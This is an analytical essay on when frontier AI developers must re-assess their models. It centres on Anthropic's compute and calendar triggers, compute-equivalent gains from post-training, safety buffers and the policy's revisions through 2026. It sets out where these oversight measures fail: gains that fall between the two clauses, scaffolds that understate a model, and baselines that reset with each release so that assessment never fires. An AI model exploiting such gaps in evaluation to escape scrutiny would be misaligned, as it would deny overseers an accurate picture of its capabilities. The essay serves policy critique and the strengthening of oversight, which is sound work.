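Fine-tuning, prompts and tools improve different skills, and researchers usually report each improvement on a different test. Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Anthropic's 2025 policy links to their paper.

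Suppose a model scores 50 on a test, and 60 once it has a calculator. If a model of the same design would need five times the training compute to score 60 without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5x. Effective compute is measured in the same unit, so in principle one trigger could cover progress both in pretraining and after it.

Davidson and colleagues used published results and ran no experiments, so they could often give only a minimum for a gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned by its developers to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on that test the tools had the same effect as increasing training compute more than 20 times.

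In other cases they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. One technique, which trains a model to check each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, raised a score by 8 points. Training with about 200 times more compute had raised it by 20. The step-by-step checking was therefore worth about 8x:

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

### Large gains at little cost

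The survey examined fourteen enhancements in detail and sorted them into five classes. This table gives one example of each:

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
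| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5x on two easier tests; over 67x on two harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x, and many by more than 20x, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A single enhancement could therefore take a model past Anthropic's 4x step in effective compute while barely changing its raw compute.

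Some enhancements make a model much more expensive to run. The expense matters to a business with millions of customers, but very little to an attacker who needs one good answer. When an enhancement costs little, many people besides the developer can use it to improve a model.

### Where the measure breaks down

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in their individual figures. Some of the models they compared were trained in ways that did not make the best use of compute, which distorts the comparison. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied on a large Google model that was trained on too little text for its size, and the gains were much smaller with newer models. Researchers also tend to publish the tests where their own technique does well.

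A very large estimated gain may only mean that extra compute hardly improves scores on that test. When Davidson and colleagues applied the straight-line method to a hard mathematics benchmark, the estimated gain from combining cleaner data with a vote among many answers was 1,200,000x. They called some of the results implausible.

The calculation isn't possible for many agents. A plain language model can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can. This is a problem for a safety framework, because working alone on a computer is one of the main abilities its tests measure.

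As with pretraining, the size of a gain depends on which scaling line researchers use. Davidson and colleagues used the line for models without the enhancement and noted that the line for enhanced models could give a different figure.

Later work on reasoning models found gains of a similar size to those in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI's central estimate was 10x, and it thought that reasoning training probably helped with a wider range of tasks than many earlier enhancements. On most of the benchmarks it examined, reasoning models scored more than five percentage points higher than their ordinary counterparts. Much of the gain comes with longer outputs, and extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text.

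### Why Anthropic counted months

Anthropic tracked these improvements by counting months because it had no metric for them, and it was studying how to include them in an overall metric. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, shows why this is difficult. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900x when human judges chose between answers, more than 130x on a few language benchmarks, and nothing on many others. Producing a single figure would require deciding which of those tests mattered.

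Months are much easier to count. A company can't postpone an assessment by choosing favourable tests, and the count continues even if the weights stay the same and all the improvement comes from users and outside engineers. The calendar clause would still require a new assessment if a new kind of scaffolding made the compute-equivalent gain meaningless.

A calendar clause treats six months as a fixed amount of progress. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's policy put post-training gains at 3x a year, an informal estimate with no reasoning behind it. If that rate is steady, the gain over six months is √3, or about 1.7x.

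There is little evidence that the rate is steady. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. As part of risk research at SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to derive a trend from the 2023 survey in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data was insufficient without new experiments. One problem is that nearly all the enhancements in the survey date from 2022 and 2023, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, and two years is a short period for calculating an annual rate.

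Progress can also come suddenly. A 10x gain like the one from early reasoning models equals about two years of progress at 3x a year. If a company adopted such a technique a week after its last assessment, the calendar clause would not require another assessment for nearly six months. The compute clause might require one sooner, but only if the company measured the model after its reasoning training.

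A faster rate causes a similar problem. If post-training gains sped up from 3x to 9x a year, six months would bring a gain of 3x instead of 1.7x, but the clause would still require a re-test on the same date. To keep the gain between tests at 1.7x, the company would have to test every three months. If progress slowed instead, experts would spend weeks re-testing a model that had hardly changed.

The clause also sets the same six-month period for every dangerous ability, although some skills improve much faster than others. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training helps most where software can easily check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Six months may therefore be too long for a threshold that depends on coding and needlessly short for one that depends on skills that are harder to train.

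These are good reasons to doubt that six months is the right interval, but not to drop the calendar clause. Until someone can measure post-training gains reliably, a rule without the clause could miss most of them.

### Gains that fall between the clauses

Pretraining growth and post-training gains add to the ability of the same model. If they multiply,

total growth = growth from pretraining × gain after pretraining

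Suppose a new model has 3x the effective compute of the last one assessed, measured at the end of pretraining. Better fine-tuning and tools then add a gain of 2x, and five months have passed since the assessment. The combined gain is 6x, which is more than Anthropic's 4x step. Yet neither clause requires a new assessment, because 3x is less than 4x and five months is less than six.

Anthropic's rule required a model to meet "at least one of" the two conditions, so partial progress towards both did not trigger an assessment. None would be required until the sixth month, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered one sooner.

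A company could mostly close this gap by testing both the new model and the baseline model with fine-tuning, tools and full thinking time, and counting the whole improvement towards the 4x. It would still need a calendar clause or repeated measurements to catch gains made after release. Anthropic allowed for preliminary assessments of existing models "as needed", which could have covered some of those gains.

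*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds Anthropic's figure of 3x a year for gains after pretraining to pretraining growth of over 10x a year. Multiplying the two gives about 30x a year, but this is only a rough guide to the total, which could be smaller or larger.

The combined gain from several enhancements could be smaller than the product of their separate gains because enhancements overlap, as improvements in pretraining do. Davidson and colleagues suspected that it would be much smaller for techniques used on the same task, though they had too little data to test this. One of their examples, the competitive programming system AlphaCode, offers some support. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model that generated 1,000 candidate solutions for each problem. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but fell slightly after three of the six additions.

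A better pretrained model may gain more from post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them to consider possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute generally raised scores more for models pretrained on more games.

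Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematics. All their models were tiny by commercial standards. The pattern was also less reliable on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to the top score. If the pattern holds for the largest models, a company can't measure the gain from a training recipe on its old model and assume the same gain on a bigger one. The product of 3x and 2x in the earlier example would then be too low.

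The chess experiments also suggest that a compute clause that tracks only pretraining may cover a shrinking share of the training that improves a model. As the total budget rose, the best results came from spending a larger share of it on reinforcement learning. For one of the smallest models, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

### Allowing for gains still to come

An assessment has to cover the months until the next one, so testers need to estimate how much a model could improve in that time. Anthropic asked for informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. It hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk, which suggests that it did not yet trust them for that purpose.

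The forecasts deliberately covered only techniques that Anthropic counted as widely accessible, meaning that a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. This excluded methods that only a rival laboratory or a wealthy state could apply.

Forecasting the average gain is hard, and forecasting which tasks will improve may be harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen post-training runs on two small models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Signals measured before training, such as how often the original model or a larger model solved a problem, together explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one model and 24% for the other.

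In the same study, however, separate training runs on the same starting model largely improved the same rarely solved problems, while results for the two starting models matched only weakly. A company could therefore learn more from a few trial runs on the model in question than from a general rating of how hard each task is. Duan tested only mathematics, and the pattern may not hold for biology or hacking.

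Testers can also leave headroom by making a warning test easier to trigger. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering the success rate that counts as a pass, citing Anthropic's 2023 rule of one success in ten attempts. The chess results partly support this. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the models' success with a single attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed success within sixteen attempts. Giving the models sixteen attempts in a test before that training would probably have revealed much of what they later did reliably. It would not have revealed everything, because on hard puzzles the training also brought out correct moves that the models had almost never chosen.

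In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expressed its allowance for further development in months. It used the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. METR extended the trend aggressively by six months and found that further development would still pose a low risk of the kinds it studied. It could not rule out a break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. Like a calendar clause, this kind of forecast is therefore weakest when progress comes in a burst.

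Few outsiders can judge whether a company has left enough room for post-training gains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gave one framework 25% for its account of such gains. The company promised to include the uncertainty about them in its assessments but did not state the size of that uncertainty or of any safety buffer. The graders also wanted companies to treat reasoning models separately, because users can often make these models more capable by paying for more computation while they reason.

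Davidson and colleagues thought that a company might need less headroom if it monitored how customers used its model and blocked dangerous enhancements. That could work while the model stays on the company's servers, but it offers no protection once somebody has stolen the weights.

### How much do testers draw out?

Every re-assessment depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and still treating the result as a lower bound. Anthropic set a less demanding minimum of basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

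The choice of scaffold alone can change a model's score considerably. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), a personal blog post that cites a public leaderboard, compares Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The model scored 58.0% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and 81.8% with an outside scaffold, ForgeCode. If both entries are sound, a company that tested the model only with its own scaffold would have underestimated what it could score on this benchmark by nearly 24 percentage points.

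Specialised scaffolds don't always help, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial products with METR's simpler default scaffolds. Claude Code did not increase the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did not increase that of GPT-5. The difference may be that teams on a public leaderboard can tune their scaffolds to that test. A developer can't assume that its own product brings out the most a model can do, so it has to try several scaffolds.

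There is much less public evidence on how well companies elicit dangerous abilities from their own models. METR, a specialist evaluator, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly from its own tests and the model's written reasoning. It also relied on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities, some of which it had to take on trust.

Testers who miss a new technique may also underestimate how much a model has grown, so the compute clause may fail to require a comprehensive assessment.

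The calendar clause would eventually require a re-test, but one that used the same weak methods could miss the same abilities. The model would then pass and become the new baseline, and the company would not have to test it again for another six months.

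## How much can a model gain between two required assessments?

On Anthropic's own rough figures, its newest model could gain almost 6x before the 2025 rule required another comprehensive assessment, and about 8x by the time the company finished it. The inputs come from a footnote in which Anthropic estimated how fast the leading models improved between about 2018 and May 2024. Training compute grew 4.2x a year, better algorithms added the equivalent of another 2.8x, and post-training added 3x, which the company called an informal estimate. Together they give

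4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35x a year

This rate describes a series of new models. A model already on sale gains only from post-training, or about 1.7x in six months.

### How long each step takes

If growth is steady, the time a developer takes to reach a given step is

days = 365 × ln(step) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 4x step at 35x a year, that is 365 × 1.386 ÷ 3.555, or about 142 days. The second column of the table below counts all three sources of growth. The third leaves out post-training, which reduces the yearly rate to about 11.8x.

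| Size of step | All gains (35x a year) | Pretraining only (11.8x a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 71 days | 103 days |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 142 days | 205 days |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 184 days | 265 days |

Whether a model first reaches Anthropic's 4x compute threshold or the six-month limit (about 183 days) depends on which gains count toward the threshold. If every gain counts, the model reaches the threshold about six weeks before the six-month limit. If only pretraining gains count, as Anthropic planned, the six-month limit comes about three weeks before the model reaches the threshold.

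In the second case, the model gains 3.4x from pretraining in six months and 1.7x from post-training, or 5.9x in total. Anthropic then hoped to finish testing within about a month. If development continued at the same pace during testing, by the time of the decision the newest model would be about 8x ahead of the last one assessed.

The compute and calendar clauses trigger an assessment at the same time when growth is 16x a year, because six months at that rate gives exactly 4x. With the three-month interval of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the compute clause would trigger first only if growth exceeded 256x a year. For Google's 6x step and three-month interval, the figure is about 1,300x. At any ordinary pace, then, the calendar clause determined when most assessments were due under those early rules, and the compute clause mattered mainly when a single training run brought a large jump.

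### The same sum with newer estimates

Estimates from 2026 are similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at 5x a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's 4.2x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives 5x for compute, and cites a 2024 study that put algorithmic gains at 2x to 6x a year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute growth of 10x to 30x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10x, which it describes as conservative and towards the lower end of published estimates.

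The benchmark scores of finished models offer a check that doesn't require multiplying separate gains. On the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The average slope of their scaling lines was 0.168, so the equivalent growth in effective compute is

e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 26x a year

| Basis of the estimate | Growth per year | Time to 4x | Growth in six months |
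|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms 2x | 10x | 220 days | 3.2x |
| Scores of finished models | 26x | 155 days | 5.1x |
| Compute 5x, algorithms 6x | 30x | 149 days | 5.5x |
| The same, with a further 3x for post-training | 90x | 112 days | 9.5x |

The last row probably counts some gains twice. Ho and colleagues also estimated 6x a year for algorithms, but from finished models, whose scores already include some of the benefit of post-training. The first row may leave out post-training altogether. Including Anthropic's 3x for post-training brings it to 30x again.

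About 30x a year is therefore a reasonable central figure for all gains combined, though uncertainty in the slope alone could put the score-based estimate anywhere from 16x to 98x. At 30x a year, a compute clause that counted every gain would require a new assessment after about five months, and a six-month calendar clause would allow 5.5x growth between assessments.

### When progress speeds up

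Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly multiple. In a footnote to its 2026 policy, Anthropic gives the example of 9x a year becoming 81x. The 2025 policy applied the same idea to its higher threshold for AI research automation, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of growth at the old rate of 35x a year into one. Anthropic rounded that growth to 1,000x.

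At twice the old pace, a model reaches 2x in about 36 days, 4x in 71 and 6x in 92, half the time each took before. The calendar clause still triggers an assessment after six months, by which time the newest model has gained 35x instead of 5.9x.

The next table shows the total gain when each clause applies alone. The figures in brackets include another month of growth while the developer tests the model.

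| Clause | At 35x a year | At twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.4x (3.3x) | 5.9x (11x) |
| Six months | 5.9x (8x) | 35x (64x) |
| 4x, counting all gains | 4x (5.4x) | 4x (7.2x) |
| 4x, counting pretraining only | 7.4x (10x) | 7.4x (13x) |

A compute clause requires tests sooner when progress speeds up, but only if the developer measures often enough. A company that checked once a quarter could detect a 4x step weeks late. The month of testing also doesn't get shorter, so a model gains about 1.8x in that time at the doubled pace, compared with 1.3x at the old pace.

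The last row assumes that pretraining and post-training speed up together. If all the extra progress came after pretraining instead, a compute clause that tracks only pretraining would still take 205 days to trigger. The faster pace would not make either clause trigger sooner, and the calendar clause would again come first, after a total gain of 35x.

Progress has sped up at least once since these rules began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same change on their scale, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Using their average slope, the time needed for a 4x gain fell from about 242 days to 123.

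Anthropic lengthened its calendar clause from three months to six that October. On the same figures, three months at the earlier pace allowed a 1.7x gain, while six months at the later pace allowed 7.8x. Anthropic could hardly have known this when it made the change, because much of the evidence for the faster trend comes from models released afterward. A fixed number of months can come to permit several times as much growth before anyone has the data to see it.

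The rate of improvement may have doubled a second time, at least at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

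If Anthropic had been improving at 30x a year before that, a 4x gain would now take about 78 days, or 53 to 99 days across METR's interval. A six-month clause would allow a gain of about 25x, with a range of 13x to 117x.

These conversions are rougher than the scores. If training compute still grows 5x a year, the new pace implies that better methods contribute nearly 130x a year, up from 6x. That is possible, but the index may instead have started to rise more for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. A summary by Globaia adds that the speed-up falls to 1.4x when the trend includes other companies' models. At 1.4x, a 4x gain would take about 106 days.

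A company that planned to shorten its calendar clause whenever progress sped up would learn of the change late. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and with a realistic amount of noise, their method took two to three months to detect it. If the old pace was 35x a year, a model would gain between 3.3x and 5.9x in that time. When they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and a company that waited for firmer evidence would delay its response further.

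### Would the buffers have held?

The 6x buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy left a 1.5x margin after a full 4x interval. At 3x a year, post-training adds about 1.3x in three months and about 1.7x in six, so it would use up that margin in about four and a half months.

Training during the tests also uses up some of that room, about 1.2x in a month. What remains covers only about two months of post-training gains, so even the three-month rule was slightly too loose in the worst case:

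4 × 1.23 × 1.32 ≈ 6.5x

That case requires 4x pretraining growth within three months, more than twice the average. At the average pace, a model would gain 2.4x from all sources in three months and 3.3x by the end of a month of testing. Both figures are well within a 6x buffer, leaving room for a moderate unexpected gain.

The six-month interval needed a larger buffer. If *G* is yearly growth from all sources, the buffer must be at least

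*G*^((months between assessments + months of testing) ÷ 12)

For *G* = 35, six months between assessments and one month of testing, the required buffer is about 8x. If Anthropic had kept its 6x buffer, six months of average growth would have used up nearly all of it before testing began. At twice the pace, the required buffer is 64x. A warning test set that far below a threshold would probably be triggered by models that are far from dangerous, so the company would learn little from it.

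Google's 2024 buffer was 6x, the same size as its compute interval. If a model grew by the full 6x before testing began, a month of testing at the old pace of growth would take it past the buffer, to about 8x. Google's three-month interval would usually have prevented this, since average growth over three months was only 2.4x. The buffer therefore depended on Google testing on schedule, even when the compute clause did not yet require a test.

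### Where the counting starts

All these calculations measure growth from the last model that had a comprehensive assessment. A rule that measures growth from the previous release can allow far more growth between assessments.

In the earlier example of releases that each improve on the last by 1.5x, a 4x rule that measures from the last fully assessed model fires at the fourth release, and again at the eighth. If every release becomes the new baseline, the rule never fires, and by the eighth release the total is

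1.5^8 ≈ 26x

At 35x a year, a gain of 1.5x takes about six weeks, so a developer could make all eight releases in eleven months. A six-month calendar clause would help if it ran from the last comprehensive assessment, because it would require a new one shortly after the fourth release. If the count also restarted at each release, it would never get past six weeks, and the clause would never require an assessment.

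With this kind of baseline, a developer can avoid an assessment, even unintentionally, by releasing more often. Under a 4x rule, two releases of 5.1x each would both trigger an assessment, but three releases of just under 3x each would produce the same total growth without triggering any. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy compares new models with those whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, including in the system cards published with releases, so its baseline can move similarly.

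Even if a developer measures each model against the last assessed one, a model can gain more than 4x before it is assessed. If the developer measures only finished models and each is three times better than the one before, the first reaches 3x and needs no assessment, but the second reaches 9x. To catch the second model at 4x, the developer has to measure it during training.

### What the sums leave out

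Progress is less steady than the formula assumes, so an average rate gives a poor estimate of how far the newest model has moved since its last test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast. A single release can also be well ahead of the trend. A comment on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as placing Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That is about five months of extra progress, which at 30x a year corresponds to growth of more than 4x, enough on its own to trigger Anthropic's old rule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the same line.

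The rates may also depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they estimated, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as models get larger. If they are right, a company that slowed the growth of its training compute would also gain less from better algorithms. Multiplying its lower compute growth rate by the usual 2.8x would overestimate its progress. The same calculation might underestimate progress at a company that suddenly expanded its compute.

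The most serious omission in a compute clause is any allowance for the fact that equal multiples of effective compute need not bring equal increases in danger. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scale and METR's time horizons. By their figures, a 4x increase in effective compute makes the tasks a model can complete about half the time roughly 2.4 times as long. For an early model, that might mean going from two minutes to five. For a later one, it could mean going from three and a half hours to more than eight, a full working day. Both changes count the same under a compute clause, although the second could let a model take over far more of a person's job.

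Dangerous projects often require many steps to go right. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each 4x increase in effective compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step:

| Effective compute | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 40% | 0.6% |
| 4x | 20% | 11% |
| 16x | 10% | 35% |
| 64x | 5% | 60% |

The first 4x increase makes success almost 18 times as likely, but the model still usually fails. The second adds 24 percentage points, which might turn an unreliable assistant into a useful one. If the capability threshold were a 30% chance of success, a model would appear well below it at 4x and could already be above it by the next assessment.

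Real skills may follow a different curve. One missing piece of knowledge could limit a model through several 4x increases in effective compute until a small improvement in training data supplied it. The model might then cross a threshold after its effective compute grew by only 1.2x, long before the compute clause required a new assessment. To choose a safe interval, a developer would need to know how quickly the dangerous skill improves near its threshold. It can learn that only by testing the skill at several levels of effective compute.

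## Why did Anthropic lengthen its trigger and later drop the fixed multiple?

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month testing interval in its first rule to six months, because the shorter one had left its staff too little time to test thoroughly. It also dropped the 6x safety buffer, which it had no reliable way to measure. It kept the 4x step until February 2026, when it replaced the step with scheduled public reports and its own judgement of whether a model had become significantly more capable.

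### The lapses of the first year

Alongside the new policy of October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the old one. It admitted four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an update.
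- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to show that the 6x buffer was in place.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. This is easy to accept for the late round, because three days add only about 3% at the company's own estimate of 35x growth a year, and the testers used the time to improve their elicitation.

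The techniques missing from the tests could have mattered more. If effective compute grows 35x a year, a test that omits a technique worth a 2x gain understates a model by about 71 days of progress. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

The lapse over the buffer was harder to fix. Anthropic could not predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this was safe enough while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. In the meantime, a model could pass its tests in that area without anyone knowing whether it was 6x or only 2x away from the threshold.

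Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own account of all this. As a partial check, Anthropic promised in the new policy to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer would examine whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were correct.

### From three months to six

Anthropic said the three-month interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and left them less time to improve their methods. If a round of tests takes a month, a team on a three-month cycle has two months to analyse the results and build better tests for the next round.

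The change more than doubled the time allowed between results. Anthropic had judged its 2024 round late by its completion date, so the old rule allowed three months between completed rounds. Under the new rule, a comprehensive assessment became due after six months, and the company then had "ideally" about another month to complete it, so a three-day delay would no longer have broken the rule. Unless the compute clause required more, this meant a round about every seven months, or about five in three years instead of twelve.

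Whether this was a good trade depends on how much the tests improved. Just before a new result arrives, the developer's picture of its newest model can be wrong by roughly

ability the last test missed × growth since that test

Growth of 35x a year amounts to 2.4x in three months and about 8x in seven. If hurried testers miss a 5x gain, the developer's estimate is about 12x too low after three months. If testers with more time miss only 1.5x, the error is also about 12x after seven months. The longer interval therefore helps only if the extra time cuts what testers miss by a factor of more than about 3.3.

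That is possible, since a single overlooked technique can be worth more than 5x. But Anthropic didn't quantify the improvement it expected, and it could instead have hired more testers, or kept a short quarterly test and run the thorough one twice a year. The new preliminary assessments resembled this second option but had no fixed schedule.

Other changes made the assessments more flexible. Anthropic's board used to approve the evaluations in advance, but the most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. A fixed test could also miss a new danger, or flag a model long before it was dangerous. Instead of committing to particular tests, the company now had to make a case that the model was far enough from each capability threshold. It also replaced its 1% figure for elicitation with a general requirement to match the efforts of realistic attackers.

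These changes suited a field whose methods were still developing, but they made the policy harder to enforce. Under the 2023 policy, an employee could compare a test result with a published pass mark. From October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was strong enough, and either could resolve unintentional ambiguities in the policy. The 4x step and the six-month limit were among the few numbers left in the policy.

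### Decisions under the six-month rule

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025, and the May 2025 version kept both clauses unchanged. In March 2025, however, the company dropped a related promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

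Anthropic had to write a Capability Report only when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, and it promised to publish a summary of the report when it released the model. Decisions about models below that bar were therefore less visible.

Outsiders therefore knew least about the decisions not to test, which a trigger is meant to control. For example, the system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives no measured multiple, so a reader who knows the date of the last comprehensive assessment can check only the six-month clause.

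The public could learn even less about models that Anthropic used only internally. The rule applied to these models too, but Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the 2024 policy that it expected to share the details of their evaluations with a US government body instead of publishing them.

Anthropic also created a non-numerical trigger while the 4x rule was still in force. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its lower research-automation threshold. Anthropic published such a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

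This promise had one advantage over the 4x rule because its baseline was always Opus 4.5. A long series of small improvements would eventually require a report, and so would every later model above that level. Its weakness was the word "clearly", which left the decision to Anthropic. Two weeks later the company adopted a similar approach for the whole policy.

### Why the 4x step went

Anthropic justified Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, mainly by pointing to competition. Its earlier policies had promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. But Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought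 the whole industry should do.

Most of the news coverage was about the promise to pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. The company blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. A footnote in the 2024 policy had already allowed a milder exception, letting the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

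Competition is a reason not to pause alone, but it does not explain why Anthropic stopped using the 4x step. A company can re-test its models at every fourfold increase whatever its rivals do, and re-testing is a small burden compared with halting training. The changelog gives no separate reason for removing the multiple and describes version 3.0 only as a "comprehensive rewrite".

A more likely reason is that the tests were hard to interpret. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news article, Anthropic said that several models had come close to critical levels, but that there was no definitive way to tell whether they had reached them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

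A re-assessment trigger is most useful when the assessment can show whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the results are unclear for one model and again for a successor with four times the effective compute, the developer has spent weeks on the second assessment and still doesn't know whether the new model has crossed it. The developer may then learn more by studying how people could misuse the model and whether its safeguards would stop them.

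The new policy follows this reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in detail beforehand which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, so it asked developers to present a strong argument for safety instead. The new Risk Reports describe a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place, then assess the overall risk.

The reports also made a trigger less necessary. Under the old rule, the 4x step determined which models needed a thorough examination. Version 3.0 required a report every three to six months on all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, however little they had changed. Anthropic then needed a trigger only for models that appeared between reports.

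Even so, the difficulty of interpreting tests is a better reason to add the reports than to remove the fixed multiple. Anthropic could have kept requiring a separate analysis for every new model that reached 4x.

### What the July 2026 version requires

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. In April it reworded its research-automation threshold, which Anthropic described as a clarification, and later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews. A May revision changed the rules for models that appear between reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and under it Anthropic must publish an analysis on three occasions:

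- Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and on some internal ones.
- When it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis of that model.
- It publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed for those risks. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

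The table compares this with the rule it replaced:

| Piece | Rule of 2025 | Rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Effective compute, and months of post-training gains | Capability of public models, risk from internal models, and months since the last report |
| Size of the step | 4x, or six months | "Significantly" more, or three to six months |
| Baseline model | The last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment | All models with a published risk analysis |
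| Models covered | New and existing models, including those in training | Models in public or internal use |
| Action required | A comprehensive assessment | A Risk Report, or a published analysis of one model |
| Deadline | "Ideally" within about a month | At public deployment, or 30 days after a finding about an internal model |
| Safety buffer | "Sufficiently" below the threshold, with a forecast to the next round | None |

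#### A judgement in place of a number

Anthropic does not define "significantly". Two people with the same test scores and scaling line could work out roughly whether a model had reached 4x, but they could easily disagree about whether it was significantly more capable, and neither could prove the other wrong.

This leaves the annual compliance review with less to examine. Under the 2025 rule, a reviewer with access to the company's records could ask for the measured multiple and compare it with 4x. The reviewer can confirm under the 2026 rule that somebody made a determination and that the analysis followed on time. The review still doesn't cover whether the determination was right.

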